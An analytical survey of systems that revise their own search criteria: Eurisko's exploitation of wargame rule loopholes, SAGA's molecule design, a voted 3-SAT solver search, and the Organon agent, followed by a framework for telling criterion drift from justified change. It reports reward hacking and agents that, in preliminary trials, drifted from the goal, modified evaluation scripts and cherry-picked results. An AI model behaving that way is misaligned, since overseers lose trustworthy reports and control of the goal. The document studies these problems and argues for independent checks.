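Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules for designing ships and fleets filled more than a hundred pages, and the designs usually decided the battles. Lenat added 146 units about the game by hand and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that a fleet much like this was the best possible, and most human entrants brought something similar.

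Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and listed the differences between winner and loser. From these differences it proposed several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule passed, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The remaining rules then limited which changes it tried next. One of the most general was that the right choice is almost always nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships where the game allowed 100, and most of them were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles.

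In a typical battle, the opponent's 20 ships destroyed 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost 5 of their own. After the fourth exchange, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Most battles at the tournament took two to four hours, but most of Eurisko's took a few minutes because several opponents resigned after a round or two. Eurisko won the national tournament in July 1981, though no one connected with the program had ever played the game.

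Many of the program's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Such discoveries count as drift only if they depart from what the people in charge wanted, and Lenat wanted to win the tournament.

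The organisers changed the game's rules for 1982 and made many of the old designs illegal, but Eurisko's more general learned rules remained useful. The advice to be nearly extreme quickly led to a ship with huge firepower and practically no defence, which became an important part of the new fleet, and Eurisko won again. This second win is the best evidence that some of the rules it had learned were worth keeping, since they still helped after the game had changed.

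After about every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, removed rules he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of computing on the game, which implies roughly a hundred such reviews. He divided the credit for the 1981 win about 60 to 40 between himself and the program, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The program came up with all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important. Exceptions included fighters that carried their own launching equipment and so needed no carrier, a tactic Lenat says Eurisko found more or less by accident.

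The split is Lenat's estimate of his own contribution, and he gives no method for it. His reviews matter more than the exact figures, because by deleting and rewarding rules he decided which revisions to Eurisko's criterion would last. His regular supervision may have removed many bad revisions before they could do harm. The tournaments were a real external test of the fleets, because the opponents had no stake in the program's success, but they did not test whether rewriting the rules made the fleets good. To test that, Lenat would have needed to compare Eurisko with a version whose rules stayed fixed and with one that he left alone. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so a player could apparently arrive at most of the design by other means.

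Eurisko's results in other fields were uneven. In 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered about a thousand concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 valuable new rules. It found no powerful rules specific to set theory or number theory. It did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips. About one candidate in 500 was interesting, and a rule about symmetry led to a compact new device. Lenat concluded that such programs suit fields that people have hardly explored and that a computer can simulate.

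### What AM and Eurisko showed

In the best-known critique, *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that AM performed impressively but that Lenat's account left its techniques obscure. Other researchers could not easily tell which ideas had produced the results, and so could not build on them.

The surviving accounts support this complaint. The usual count of AM's rules is 243, but Greiner gives 350, and Lenat acknowledged that the 243 rules printed in English corresponded to about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large. The accounts also differ on how AM discovered primes. In Lenat's version, a rule about extreme cases made AM look at numbers with exactly two divisors. Kenneth Haase, who rebuilt parts of both programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, credits a rule about overlapping classes, which found that some factorisations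 are pairs.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown stressed the role of AM's representation language in its success. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program and edited the program without regard to its meaning. For example, by replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set whose elements are all sets, AM obtained a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Such edits often worked because Lisp has deep roots in mathematics. Lenat admitted that, in this light, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". Lisp has no such connection with heuristics, which would explain why Eurisko needed years of redesign before its edits to rules were useful.

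This explanation partly answers Ritchie and Hanna's criticism, because it gives a mechanism that others can check. It also weakens the claim that AM's rules of interest were responsible for its discoveries. If most short programs near a good mathematical concept define another good concept, even a poorly guided search will find some good ones.

Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, thought the explanation incomplete. He argued that a good starting language is not enough, because a discovery program keeps adding to its language, and discovery stops if the program's existing methods can't work on the new concepts. Haase had spent some hours with Eurisko and built a program called Cyrano, whose first version copied most of Eurisko's control structure and matched about half of AM's reported performance. So the published descriptions, together with some conversations with Lenat, were enough for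 a partial reconstruction.

His main example is the rule that took AM from sets to numbers. AM could test whether two lists were equal and whether they had the same length. A rule called CANONIZE looked for a way to transform lists so that any two of the same length became equal, and it found that replacing every element with the symbol T would do this. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T), which can serve as the number three. But Haase (1987) points out in a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, that Lenat, not AM, named these lists "Numbers", and that CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple changes to lists. The rule had nothing to work on once its objects were numbers, and AM used it exactly once. A rule that fires once, at the most important step, looks more like knowledge the programmer supplied than a general method of discovery.

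Eurisko was supposed to escape such dead ends by revising its rules whenever they stopped working. Haase judged that this had failed in one respect, because the only sign that the rules no longer suited the concepts was a fall in overall performance. He instead designed Cyrano so that every new concept took a form the program could analyse further. He still wanted rules that revised other rules, to decide which of the many permitted concepts to pursue. Cyrano does not show whether this works better. Haase wrote in 1987 that the program had not advanced far enough to show how to choose among possible new concepts.

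For decades, no one could check any of this against Eurisko's code, which Lenat said he had not kept. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame found his files in an archive of Stanford's old computer system, where they had been password-protected during his lifetime. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another programmer ran Eurisko "with almost no changes". In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has published the code with instructions for running it on a modern version of Lenat's Lisp system. AM's files are also public, but white-flame warns in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* that one of the main files is much newer than the others and may not belong with them.

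The recovery shows that Eurisko existed and ran, but no one seems to have published a systematic study of the code or reproduced H59 or the winning fleets. The most informative document so far may be the log of 20 March 1981, because it records an ordinary run rather than a selected success. In that run, Eurisko applied a rule called H1 to H1 itself. H1 looks for narrower versions of anything that is occasionally valuable but mostly useless. Eurisko chose slots of H1 at random and produced five altered copies. One had lost two words from its short description, and another had a different setting for when to print a message. Two replaced a mention of H1 with one of the new copies. Only the fifth, which narrowed the records that H1 consulted, looks like a change to how the rule would work. Soon afterwards, Eurisko copied the unit that describes the Worth slot and changed only that unit's own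 Worth, from 300 to 272.

A week later Greiner wrote that the user was still making almost all the significant changes to the system, and that he expected Eurisko to take over some of them soon. Lenat created the units for the fleet game that June. The log therefore describes the program before its most famous work, and how much it had improved by the July tournament is unknown.

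## Language-model agents that write their own objectives

Eurisko could rewrite its rules for judging what was interesting, but many of its edits were useless or broke something. A language model can turn a one-sentence description into a working scoring function and explain why the search needs it. Since late 2025, researchers have used this ability to build outer loops that revise the criterion during a search. Their systems differ mainly in how much of the scoring people still control.

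### SAGA's two loops

Du and colleagues built SAGA (Scientific Autonomous Goal-evolving Agent), which designs molecules, materials and industrial processes. A user gives it a goal in plain language and can add background text, scoring functions and starting candidates. Four modules then run in turn.

The planner reads the goal, the background and a report on the previous round, and proposes objectives. Each has a description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and sometimes a weight. An objective can score individual candidates, score the whole population, or reject candidates that break a rule.

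The implementer turns each description into code. It first looks for an existing scoring function with the same meaning. If it finds none, it searches the web for suitable methods and software, writes a new function and tests it on sample candidates. If it can't find a reliable way to compute the objective, the planner has to propose a different one.

The optimiser is the inner loop, which searches for candidates that score well on the current objectives. In each generation of the antibiotic search, a language model combines earlier molecules to produce 70 new ones and alters 7 of the best. The program then keeps 120 molecules for the next generation.

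Finally, the analyser tracks how the scores have moved, writes code to examine individual candidates, and looks for weaknesses that no current objective measures. It reports to the planner and decides whether to stop. After the last round, another agent can choose from the candidates of every round, so a good early design is not lost because the objectives later changed.

The planner changes the weights of the criterion and adds new terms to it. The goal and the background text stay the same, and both the planner and the analyser read them in every round.

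The system has three levels of human involvement. In co-pilot mode, scientists can accept or rewrite both the planner's objectives and the analyser's report. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report, and the planner decides how to respond. In autopilot mode, the system runs without human input.

### The antibiotic run

Du and colleagues used SAGA to design drugs against *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is increasingly resistant to treatment. The initial objectives rewarded predicted activity against the bacterium, novelty, low predicted toxicity, the absence of structures typical of known antibiotics, and similarity to molecules that a supplier could make. The activity score was a proxy produced by neural networks trained on laboratory screening data, so an optimiser could find molecules whose activity the networks overestimated.

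For comparison, the researchers ran Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which kept its objectives fixed. Its molecules had high predicted activity, but they were unrealistically large for drugs, and almost all fell below the threshold for drug-likeness, a standard score that combines properties such as size and flexibility.

SAGA's autopilot run showed signs of the same problem. The analyser reported that average drug-likeness fell by 0.054 in the first round and that more active molecules tended to be less drug-like (a correlation of −0.37). The molecules had also become more flexible and complex. Among the highly active ones, 80 percent contained primary amines and 40 percent contained morpholine rings, chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly.

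The planner responded with two new scores. The first, for metabolic stability, starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for each primary amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, and similar amounts for two other unstable groups. The second takes the standard drug-likeness score Q and multiplies it by penalties for complexity:

Q × 0.9^(n − 6) × 0.95^(20 × (0.45 − f)) × 0.98^((m − 400)/10).

Here n is the number of bonds around which parts of the molecule can rotate, f is the share of its carbon atoms that have four single bonds, and m is its molecular weight. The penalty for n applies only above 6, the penalty for f only below 0.45, and the penalty for m only above 400.

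A hypothetical molecule with Q = 0.6, n = 8, f = 0.35 and m = 450 has a new drug-likeness score of 0.6 × 0.81 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.40. With one primary amine and one morpholine ring, its stability score is 0.73. The optimiser multiplies the scores for all objectives, so if the predicted activity is 0.8 and we ignore the other objectives, the total is 0.23. A simpler molecule with an activity of 0.6, a drug-likeness of 0.7 and no unstable groups gets 0.42. The simpler molecule therefore ranks higher under the revised criterion, although it would have ranked lower on activity alone.

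After revisions of this kind, SAGA's best 100 molecules moved closer to combining high activity with high drug-likeness. The researchers also evaluated the molecules on eleven measures that were not available to SAGA during the run. Far more molecules from SAGA passed all eleven than molecules from the other language-model systems they tested.

It is harder to say how much of this success came from revising the objectives during the run. The human-written background text already included requests for good drug-likeness, a suitable molecular weight and no problematic chemical groups. SAGA worked out how to measure drug-likeness, which the fixed objectives had left out, but a chemist who read the same text might have included a score for it from the start.

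All three modes performed about equally well because they quickly settled on the same kinds of objective. Objectives added after the first round, including the stability score and the custom drug-likeness score, did not noticeably raise the share of molecules that passed. These two scores are clear examples of a diagnosis that led to a revision, but they don't show that the revision helped much.

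The eleven measures were also not fully independent of the objectives. One uses the same kind of activity predictor as the initial objectives, and another is the standard drug-likeness score, which the planner used as the basis for its own score. A molecule that exploited an error in the activity predictor would also pass that part of the test.

Some of SAGA's other tasks isolate the effect of the objectives better. One was to design permanent magnets without rare-earth elements. With the outer loop switched off, the same optimiser pushed magnetisation and a supply-risk index too far and produced materials that were not stable enough. The full system balanced these properties better. Another task was to design DNA sequences that activate genes in liver cells. When the researchers gave SAGA's objectives to a different optimiser, TextGrad, several of TextGrad's results improved, which suggests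 that the objectives themselves were useful. None of these comparisons involved laboratory tests.

In the magnet task, the planner also went beyond filling gaps when, in semi-pilot mode, it introduced a new index that directly penalises rare-earth elements. Du and colleagues think this index may be better than the supply-risk index they had specified. An agent with this freedom can improve on a proxy that people chose, or replace it with a worse one.

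### What the laboratory tests measured

The researchers had 28 compounds synthesised and tested them on the bacterium *E. coli*. Four inhibited growth by more than 80 percent at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with an agent that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. One of the four had minimal toxicity to human cells. These results are a useful starting point for early drug research.

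The experiment is a weak test of objective revision, though. The 28 compounds were close relatives of SAGA's designs, available from two suppliers, and a human expert picked them from those that passed the computer checks. One of the two batches came entirely from co-pilot runs, in which scientists could rewrite every objective. *E. coli* was not the bacterium that SAGA had designed for. Most importantly, the researchers report no matching batch from a search with fixed objectives, so we don't know whether such a search would have found fewer than four hits in 28.

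A second laboratory test addresses the question more directly. SAGA designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. Of 24 designs tested, three bound it, the best with a dissociation constant of 300 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding). The researchers then checked which computed scores separated the three binders from the other 21. No individual score did so at the usual level of statistical significance, but the combined score that SAGA had built did (p = 0.03).

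This result is about the objective itself, and it suggests that the revised score tracked something real. But it rests on three binders, so one or two different outcomes could have changed it. People had also supplied much of the score. Their instructions required SAGA to always include eight measures, so the planner could adjust weights and add terms but not drop any of those measures.

### A vote among scoring functions

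In their search for faster puzzle solvers, Zhang and colleagues, whose voting system appeared earlier, keep the experiments fixed but let agents revise how to interpret them. Solving one of the puzzles, known as 3-SAT, means finding yes-or-no values for N variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. Each solver attempts 100 puzzles at each size in a series, with a step limit that doubles from one size to the next. A size counts as solved if the solver finishes more than half of its puzzles. No agent may change these rules during a run.

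An objective agent writes functions that turn the resulting table of measurements into a single score. Every ten rounds, the supervising language model reviews these functions and advises the objective agent on what the next one should measure. Before the supervising model adjusts it, the weight of each function's vote is proportional to

max(τ, 0) × 0.9^a,

where a is its age in rounds and τ is its median rank correlation with the other functions. For two rankings, this correlation is the share of pairs of solvers that they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose two functions rank four solvers, which makes six pairs, and agree on five. The correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If that is a function's median and it is five rounds old, its weight is 0.67 × 0.59, or about 0.39, before the program scales all the weights to add up to one. A function that mostly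 contradicts the others gets no vote.

The vote caught some bad objectives. One function required a higher success rate than the official rule did, and so favoured solvers that did well on many small puzzles over solvers that could handle large ones. Its results differed from the consensus, and the supervising model set its weight to zero. Several functions also misread the recorded share of unsolved puzzles as a solver's chance of failure. The program stopped each batch as soon as fewer than half of the puzzles remained unsolved, so successful solvers commonly showed 49 percent unsolved however good they were.

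Agreement among the functions is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes, and a single language model, GPT-5.2, wrote all but the first. Twenty-three functions that agreed closely had 74 percent of the total weight. The supervising model was supposed to guard against such groups, but after its adjustments this group had 90 percent.

### Did revising the objective help?

The best solver from the vote was much faster than the original, even after the researchers had tuned the original's settings. On new puzzles with 1,810 variables, it needed about 125,000 steps, compared with 3.1 million for the original. With 2,560 variables, the original needed more than 38 times as many steps. To test whether the changing objective caused the improvement, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with different objectives and recorded each run's reach, the largest puzzle size that any of its solvers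 could solve. Every run began with a reach of 453.

| Objective during the search | Reach after 56 new solvers | Reach after 166 new solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving vote with supervising model | 905 | 1,280 |
| Evolving vote without supervising model | 905 | 905 |
| Expert's objective, fixed, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Expert's objective, fixed, second run | 640 | 640 |

The fixed, human-written objective produced both the best and the worst of these runs. It also produced the fastest solver in the study, which needed about 68,000 steps at 1,810 variables, a little over half as many as the best solver from the vote. The original search with the evolving vote had reached 1,810 variables. There are too few runs to show that revising the objective finds better solvers than a good fixed objective does. They may be weak evidence that revising it gives steadier results, but even that is uncertain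 because two runs with identical settings differed so much.

Shorter runs tested fixed objectives that the researchers expected to do badly. One rewarded only the success rate at 320 variables, so further progress earned no reward once a solver handled that size, and reach stayed at 453. A bad fixed objective can therefore stall a search, which is a good reason to allow some revision. But another fixed objective, written by a language model, led to a reach of 905 after 62 new solvers, about the same as the vote at that stage.

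The vote's clearest advantage was in ranking solvers. The expert's objective fitted a curve to a solver's results on small puzzles and predicted how much computation the solver would need at 2,000 variables. Nobody had tested one of the solvers beyond 320 variables, but the expert's objective ranked it second out of 414 because its results fitted a favourable curve almost perfectly. The vote ranked the same solver 172nd because many of the newer functions rewarded solvers that had already succeeded on large puzzles.

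The supervising model's last recorded adjustment gave the expert's objective a weight of zero, completing a sensible shift away from extrapolation. This adjustment came too late to affect the search. However, the same objective had guided the search to the fastest solver in a separate run where it was left unchanged, which shows that a well-reasoned revision can still discard something useful.

An objective agent that can only reinterpret existing measurements also can't discover that it should be measuring something else. In these experiments, every objective scored results on one family of puzzles, which the researchers generated around a known solution. The best solver from the vote kept its lead over the tuned original on an easier set of puzzles, but on a hard set that wasn't generated around a known solution, it needed about 124,000 steps at 640 variables, compared with 71,000 for the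 original.

Zhang and colleagues kept the experiments and the agents' roles fixed because, in preliminary trials with fewer restrictions, they saw agents drift from the goal, modify the evaluation scripts and pick out favourable results. They don't say how often this happened.

### Organon, an agent that revises its search

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, made a different choice about what the agent may revise. Their agent works on tasks that come with an official program for scoring solutions. It may not change that program, but it may revise nearly everything else.

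The agent has 100 attempts per task. It decides how many to make before its next review, and for each attempt a worker (a separate session of a language model) edits one of the earlier solutions. The agent then reads the results and can rewrite parts of its own system before it continues. It can change how it chooses which solution to build on, what it tells the workers, which solutions it keeps, what it remembers, and which diagnostic tools it uses. It can also change how it makes these revisions. The official score, the number of attempts and the record of past attempts stay fixed. If a revision doesn't work, the agent can withdraw it and keep what it learned in the meantime.

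Across 21 tasks, the Organon agent made its first revision after a median of four attempts and activated a median of 11 revisions per run. It came first on all ten programming-contest tasks, with an average performance of 2,479. EvoX averaged 2,056, the best of three other systems that used the same main language model and the same number of attempts. The scores come from private test cases that were not used in the search, so Organon's solutions did not just fit the public cases. Organon also came first on three of four tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics chips, but it did worse than EvoX and another system, ShinkaEvolve, on two geometry problems.

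These comparisons don't isolate the effect of self-revision. EvoX also revises some of its search strategy, so it isn't a fixed baseline. An equal number of attempts also doesn't mean an equal amount of work. Neither Organon's workers nor the other systems' language models could run code, but Organon's agent often added compilation checks, test runs and repairs within a single attempt. A system with a fixed search procedure might have gained much of the same benefit if its designers had included those steps. Ahmed and colleagues ran each task once and say that an improvement after a revision doesn't prove that the revision caused it.

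### The AHC008 run

The history of one contest task, AHC008, shows how such revisions build on one another. The starting program scored 3.67 million on the public test cases. None of the first five attempts improved on it. Four scored below 0.9 million, two of them after workers had rewritten almost the whole program. The agent therefore told workers to make limited edits and keep the structure that already worked. Two of the next six attempts set new records.

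The search then became too narrow. Two workers independently made the same edit, so the agent began giving each worker a list of edits already tried on that worker's program. After 19 attempts, the agent noticed that its selection rule put about 90 percent of its weight on the best program, and it began to demote programs that had repeatedly failed to yield an improvement. Later, six of eight attempts went to a cluster of nearly identical programs, while the largest gain of the run came from outside that cluster. In response, the agent split its selection rule so that about three quarters of choices would go to promising programs and the rest to branches whose topics it had not yet explored.

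The second part of this rule did not work as written, because workers labelled their topics in a format that the agent's code could not read, leaving the rule to choose from empty data. The agent discovered this when it saw that its selection log showed no topic for any program, and it corrected the code. The score alone would not have revealed the fault, because the search could still find improvements while its exploration rule did nothing useful. Until the correction, the criterion the agent used differed from the written one, so a reviewer who checked only the written rule would have missed the fault.

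A later revision did more harm. The agent grouped past edits by idea and found that the three most popular kinds of idea were running out, while a mechanism it had tried only once had brought a 9 percent gain. It concluded that the leading program needed structural change and instructed workers accordingly. One resulting edit of 88 lines lowered the score by 8 percent, and another of 72 lines lowered it by 54 percent.

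The agent then counted how often edits of different sizes had improved the program they started from.

| Size of edit | Improved the program | Average score relative to that program |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 lines | 11 of 18 | 1.013 |
| 20 to 140 lines | 24 of 61 | 1.06 |
| More than 140 lines | 1 of 11 | 0.68 |

The agent used these figures to limit the size of changes to the leading program. The table supports a ban on very large edits. It doesn't explain the two failures, since both fall in the middle group, which had the best average result. The figures also combine edits to weak and strong programs, and a weak program is usually easier to improve. The agent may have drawn a sensible rule from evidence that only partly supported it.

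The best score eventually reached 8.88 million, but the last 23 attempts set no new record. The agent attributed the stall to its own demand for structural change. That is plausible, but a search can also stall because few improvements remain within reach. Repeating the last part of the run without the demand would help distinguish the two explanations. Despite the stall, Organon's final program outperformed EvoX's on the private test cases, 1,323 to 1,265.

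Similar faults turned up in other runs, and the agent caught only some of them. On one task, a sorting error made it keep its five weakest programs and discard the strongest. It noticed the error, corrected the rule and revived a discarded program, from which the final winner descended. On another task, it found that 28 of 32 attempts had gone to repairs and only one to exploration, which was not the mix it had intended. But on a database task, the agent never detected a sign error in a rule for assigning work.

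The agent's criterion could also depart from the official score, sometimes for good reasons. On one graphics-chip task, the official program gave zero to some solutions because of how they imported a software library. These solutions worked in the agent's own tests, so it kept them as material for further attempts. On another task, the agent concluded that no higher score was possible and started to prefer simpler programs among those with equal scores. The official score did not include simplicity, though few users would object to it as a tie-breaker.

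### Who may change what

The three systems share the idea of an outer loop, but they draw the line between fixed and changeable parts in different places.

| System | What the agent may change | What stays fixed | What guides revisions during a run | What the researchers use to judge the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Objectives, their code and their weights | The written goal and background, and the optimiser | The analyser's report and the written goal | Hidden measures, and laboratory tests in two tasks |
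| The puzzle search | Scoring functions and their weights | The experiments and the agents' roles | Agreement among functions, and the supervising model's reading of the goal | Reach, and speed on new puzzles |
| Organon | The search procedure, tools, memory and its own way of revising | The official score, the number of attempts and the history | Later official scores and the agent's own diagnostics | Private test cases on the contest tasks |

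Like Organon, the coding agent in *AgentDiscover* (2026) decides during a run which earlier solutions to revisit, which directions to abandon and which strategy to follow. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an agent forms hypotheses and tests new algorithms without supervision, but a person can adjust the benchmark, the prompts and the conditions under which the system tries a radically different idea, much as a senior researcher changes the set-up between experiments.

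The choice affects how easily anyone can notice a bad revision. In Organon, the official score means the same thing at attempt 90 as at attempt 10. If a new selection rule wastes effort, the record score stops rising, which gives the agent a reason to look for the cause. This works only where a trustworthy score exists before the research begins.

SAGA is meant for problems where no such score exists, and its own totals cannot be compared between rounds. When the planner adds a stability score, for example, the formula changes, and so does every molecule's total. If the new score overlooked a common unstable group, the optimiser could still raise the total round after round, and the analyser would count this as progress. Du and colleagues could compare rounds only because chemists had chosen the eleven measures and their thresholds, and these were hidden from SAGA.

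## Telling drift from a justified change of criterion

SAGA's planner and Organon's agent both had sensible reasons for revising their criteria, but Organon's requirement for structural change may have caused a long stall. A reviewer therefore needs evidence beyond the agent's explanation to tell a good revision from drift.

### The definition

A criterion revision is drift if it moves the work away from the assigned goal and the people responsible have not knowingly accepted it. Moving away implies a comparison. Let V(c, h, b) stand for how much the work chosen under criterion c can be expected to contribute to the assigned goal, given the history h and the remaining budget b. A revision from c to c′ moves the work away from the goal if

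V(c′, h, b) < V(c, h, b).

Both sides of the comparison use the same history and budget, so a budget cut lowers both and does not count as drift. V covers all the work the criterion will go on to select, not just the next experiment. It depends only on what a well-informed person could have known at the time, because otherwise bad luck could make a good decision count as drift.

Nobody can calculate V for a real project, since that would require forecasting the results of experiments that no one has run. Reviewers have to estimate it, and they may disagree.

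Acceptance counts as informed only if the people responsible know what changed and how it affects their question. A log entry such as "search priorities refined" is not enough.

| Effect of the revision | Knowingly accepted | Not knowingly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The work serves the goal at least as well | Justified change | Unapproved improvement |
| The work serves the goal less well | Change of plan | Drift |

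A team that has lost most of its computing budget might agree to measure how often a model gives in to false beliefs instead of studying why it does. That is a change of plan, and the team is responsible for it if it is a mistake. An improvement made without approval is not drift either, but it can still break a rule the team had good reason to set.

### Problems that resemble drift

Reward hacking can occur without a change of criterion. In the antibiotic study, AlphaEvolve's objectives stayed fixed, yet it still produced high-scoring molecules that were too large to be realistic drugs. Drift doesn't require a false score, because the sycophancy agent could measure everything honestly while answering the wrong question. The two can combine, as when an agent starts to favour experiments that its evaluator overrates. One way to separate them is to restore the old criterion and rerun the search.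 If the worthless gains continue, the revision did not cause them.

Goal drift means that an agent is pursuing a goal other than the one the team assigned. An agent whose criterion has drifted may still be able to state the team's question correctly, so asking the sycophancy agent what it is supposed to find out would not reveal that it had started to rank experiments by ease.

Another problem is forming a hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as a prediction, often called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). Suppose an agent tests 50 wordings of a false claim, none of which makes a real difference, and uses the usual 5 percent significance level. On average, 2.5 wordings will seem to matter. If the agent reports that it expected one of these effects, it overstates its evidence, even if its exploration criterion never changed. It may still use a surprising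 result to decide what to study next, if it tests the idea on new data. Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses before they collect data, guards against this error.

An agent can use circular reasoning to justify revising its criterion. It might notice that its recent successes were all easy experiments, raise the weight on ease, and cite the same successes as proof that the new weight works. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a change to a research programme progressive if it led to a novel prediction, and degenerate if it only repaired the problem at hand. An agent could use a similar test to guard against circular reasoning, by forecasting what its new criterion will find that the old one would have missed, and then checking. But Lakatos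 gave no measure of degeneration and no point at which to abandon a programme, so his test doesn't establish how many failed forecasts are too many.

A planned shift from broad to narrow search can also look like drift. Suppose the team's instructions lower the weight on novelty from 0.2 to zero in equal steps over ten weeks and add the difference to the weight on information. In week five the weight on novelty is 0.1, and the agent prefers different experiments than it did at the start. The rule has not changed, because the date was always one of its inputs. But if the agent sets the weight to zero in week three, it has revised the schedule, and a reviewer has to ask whether the revision serves the goal.

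### How standards change in science

Scientists also revise their standards, and philosophers have long argued about when this is rational. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn theories, methods and standards together, as parts of a shared framework he called a paradigm. A new paradigm can therefore change which problems a field considers worth solving.

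Chemistry is one of his examples. Before Antoine Lavoisier's reforms in the eighteenth century, chemists were supposed to explain why some substances are acidic and others metallic or combustible. Lavoisier's system discarded the "principles" they had used for this, such as phlogiston. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists did not fault a theory for failing to explain such qualities. Twentieth-century chemists returned to the question with great success.

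If someone had assigned chemistry the goal of explaining these qualities, the nineteenth-century change might have looked like drift. Kuhn thought that no external standard could show whether such a change was an advance or a decline, because in a choice between paradigms there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". But people outside the search assign a research agent's goal, so reviewers can compare its work with that goal, at least if the goal is clear enough.

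Kuhn also listed five standard criteria for a good theory in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977): accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists who share them can still disagree, because the criteria are imprecise and often conflict. In *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, Ernan McMullin quotes Kuhn's view that the criteria usually change later and less than theories do. Kuhn argued that if they changed as quickly and completely as the theories they were used to judge, neither could justify the other.

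McMullin adds two ways to test a value such as simplicity. One is to see whether relying on it has led to theories that predict and explain well. The other is to explain why relying on it would do so. Ideally, each method checks the other. An agent that proposes to favor easy experiments more heavily would then need evidence that such experiments have helped answer questions like the team's, and an explanation of why they would.

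Larry Laudan agreed with Kuhn that the goals and standards of science change over time, as its theories do. As Howard Sankey explains in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (1996), Laudan treated a rule of method as a claim about means and ends that evidence can support or refute, such as the rule that anyone who wants risky theories should avoid ad hoc hypotheses. An exploration criterion can likewise be read as a claim that ranking experiments by certain weights will help find the cause of sycophancy. In Laudan's model, aims, methods and factual beliefs all support and constrain one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected Kuhn's claim that all three sometimes change together, and held that a dramatic change in one rarely if ever seriously disturbs the others.

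John Worrall objected that without some fixed principles, people can only say that science has progressed by the standards they happen to hold now. Laudan replied that a standard is not justified just because it has never changed. For research agents, Worrall's objection is a reason to keep something fixed while a criterion changes, although Laudan's reply implies that whatever is kept fixed could also be wrong.

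This philosophy is a limited guide to what makes a revision good. Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* (1986), complained that Laudan offered lists of brief examples where detailed historical studies were needed. A course handout from the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* makes the more basic criticism of Kuhn that stable values and reasoned debate about them cannot explain why science succeeds, because a cult can have both. The values also have to lead towards true theories, as consistency does, because an inconsistent theory can't be true. An agent could similarly revise its criterion slowly, and give a reason each time, while its work became less useful to the team.

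### The argument for an independent check

The case for checking an agent's revisions from outside can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first criterion is imperfect, so good research has to revise it.
2. The agent gathers its evidence for a revision under the criterion that it is revising.
3. An error in the criterion can therefore hide the evidence against itself.
4. So anyone who wants to catch such errors needs at least one check that does not depend on the current criterion.

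Fixing an agent's criterion prevents drift, and in the puzzle search a fixed objective did very well in one run, though badly in another. But agents can exploit a fixed objective too, as AlphaEvolve's oversized molecules show. Fixing the criterion also protects a team from bad revisions, but it preserves any mistake the team made at the start. This may be a good choice for a short project with a well-tested measure, but it is a poor one when nobody knows at the outset which experiments will be informative.

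A group of agents with different criteria could bring out evidence that a single agent would miss, and could correct one another. The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend argued that scientists should develop competing theories and test them against each other, because this brings more evidence to light than testing each theory alone. David Hull held that scientists check one another's work partly because their own success depends on judging it well.

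How much this helps depends on how different the agents are. In the puzzle search, the scoring functions that dominated the vote were too alike for their agreement to be strong evidence. If the agents do differ, each can provide evidence that doesn't depend on another's criterion, so using such a group is one way to provide the required independent check.

Experiments might expose an agent's error, since results can contradict any theory, whatever the agent prefers. Kuhn thought that new theories arise from anomalies, which are results that persistently fail to fit the existing paradigm. X-rays, for example, were discovered because something went wrong in normal research.

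An anomaly can appear only in an experiment that someone runs. Suppose one kind of experiment works 60 percent of the time, and an agent gives up on it for good if the first three attempts fail. The chance of this is 0.4³, or about 6 percent, and an agent this unlucky will never learn that its estimate was too low. An agent that overestimates the success rate will keep running the experiment and soon correct its mistake. Experiments are therefore better at correcting errors that lead an agent to try something than errors that lead it to avoid something.

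A team could require ten more attempts at the rejected kind of experiment, however the agent ranks it. The chance that all ten would fail is about 1 in 10,000, so the team would almost certainly discover the error. This check works only if the agent can recognise a success. If its revised criterion also changes what counts as a success, someone has to judge the results by another standard. Kuhn noticed a similar problem in debates between paradigms, where each paradigm more or less meets its own criteria.

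A check tied to the assigned goal could hold back good research if the goal is mistaken or the people who set it have changed their minds. They can openly change the goal and then update the check to match, so the check can be independent of the criterion without being permanent. The danger is that a single revision will change both the criterion and the test of whether the revision was good.

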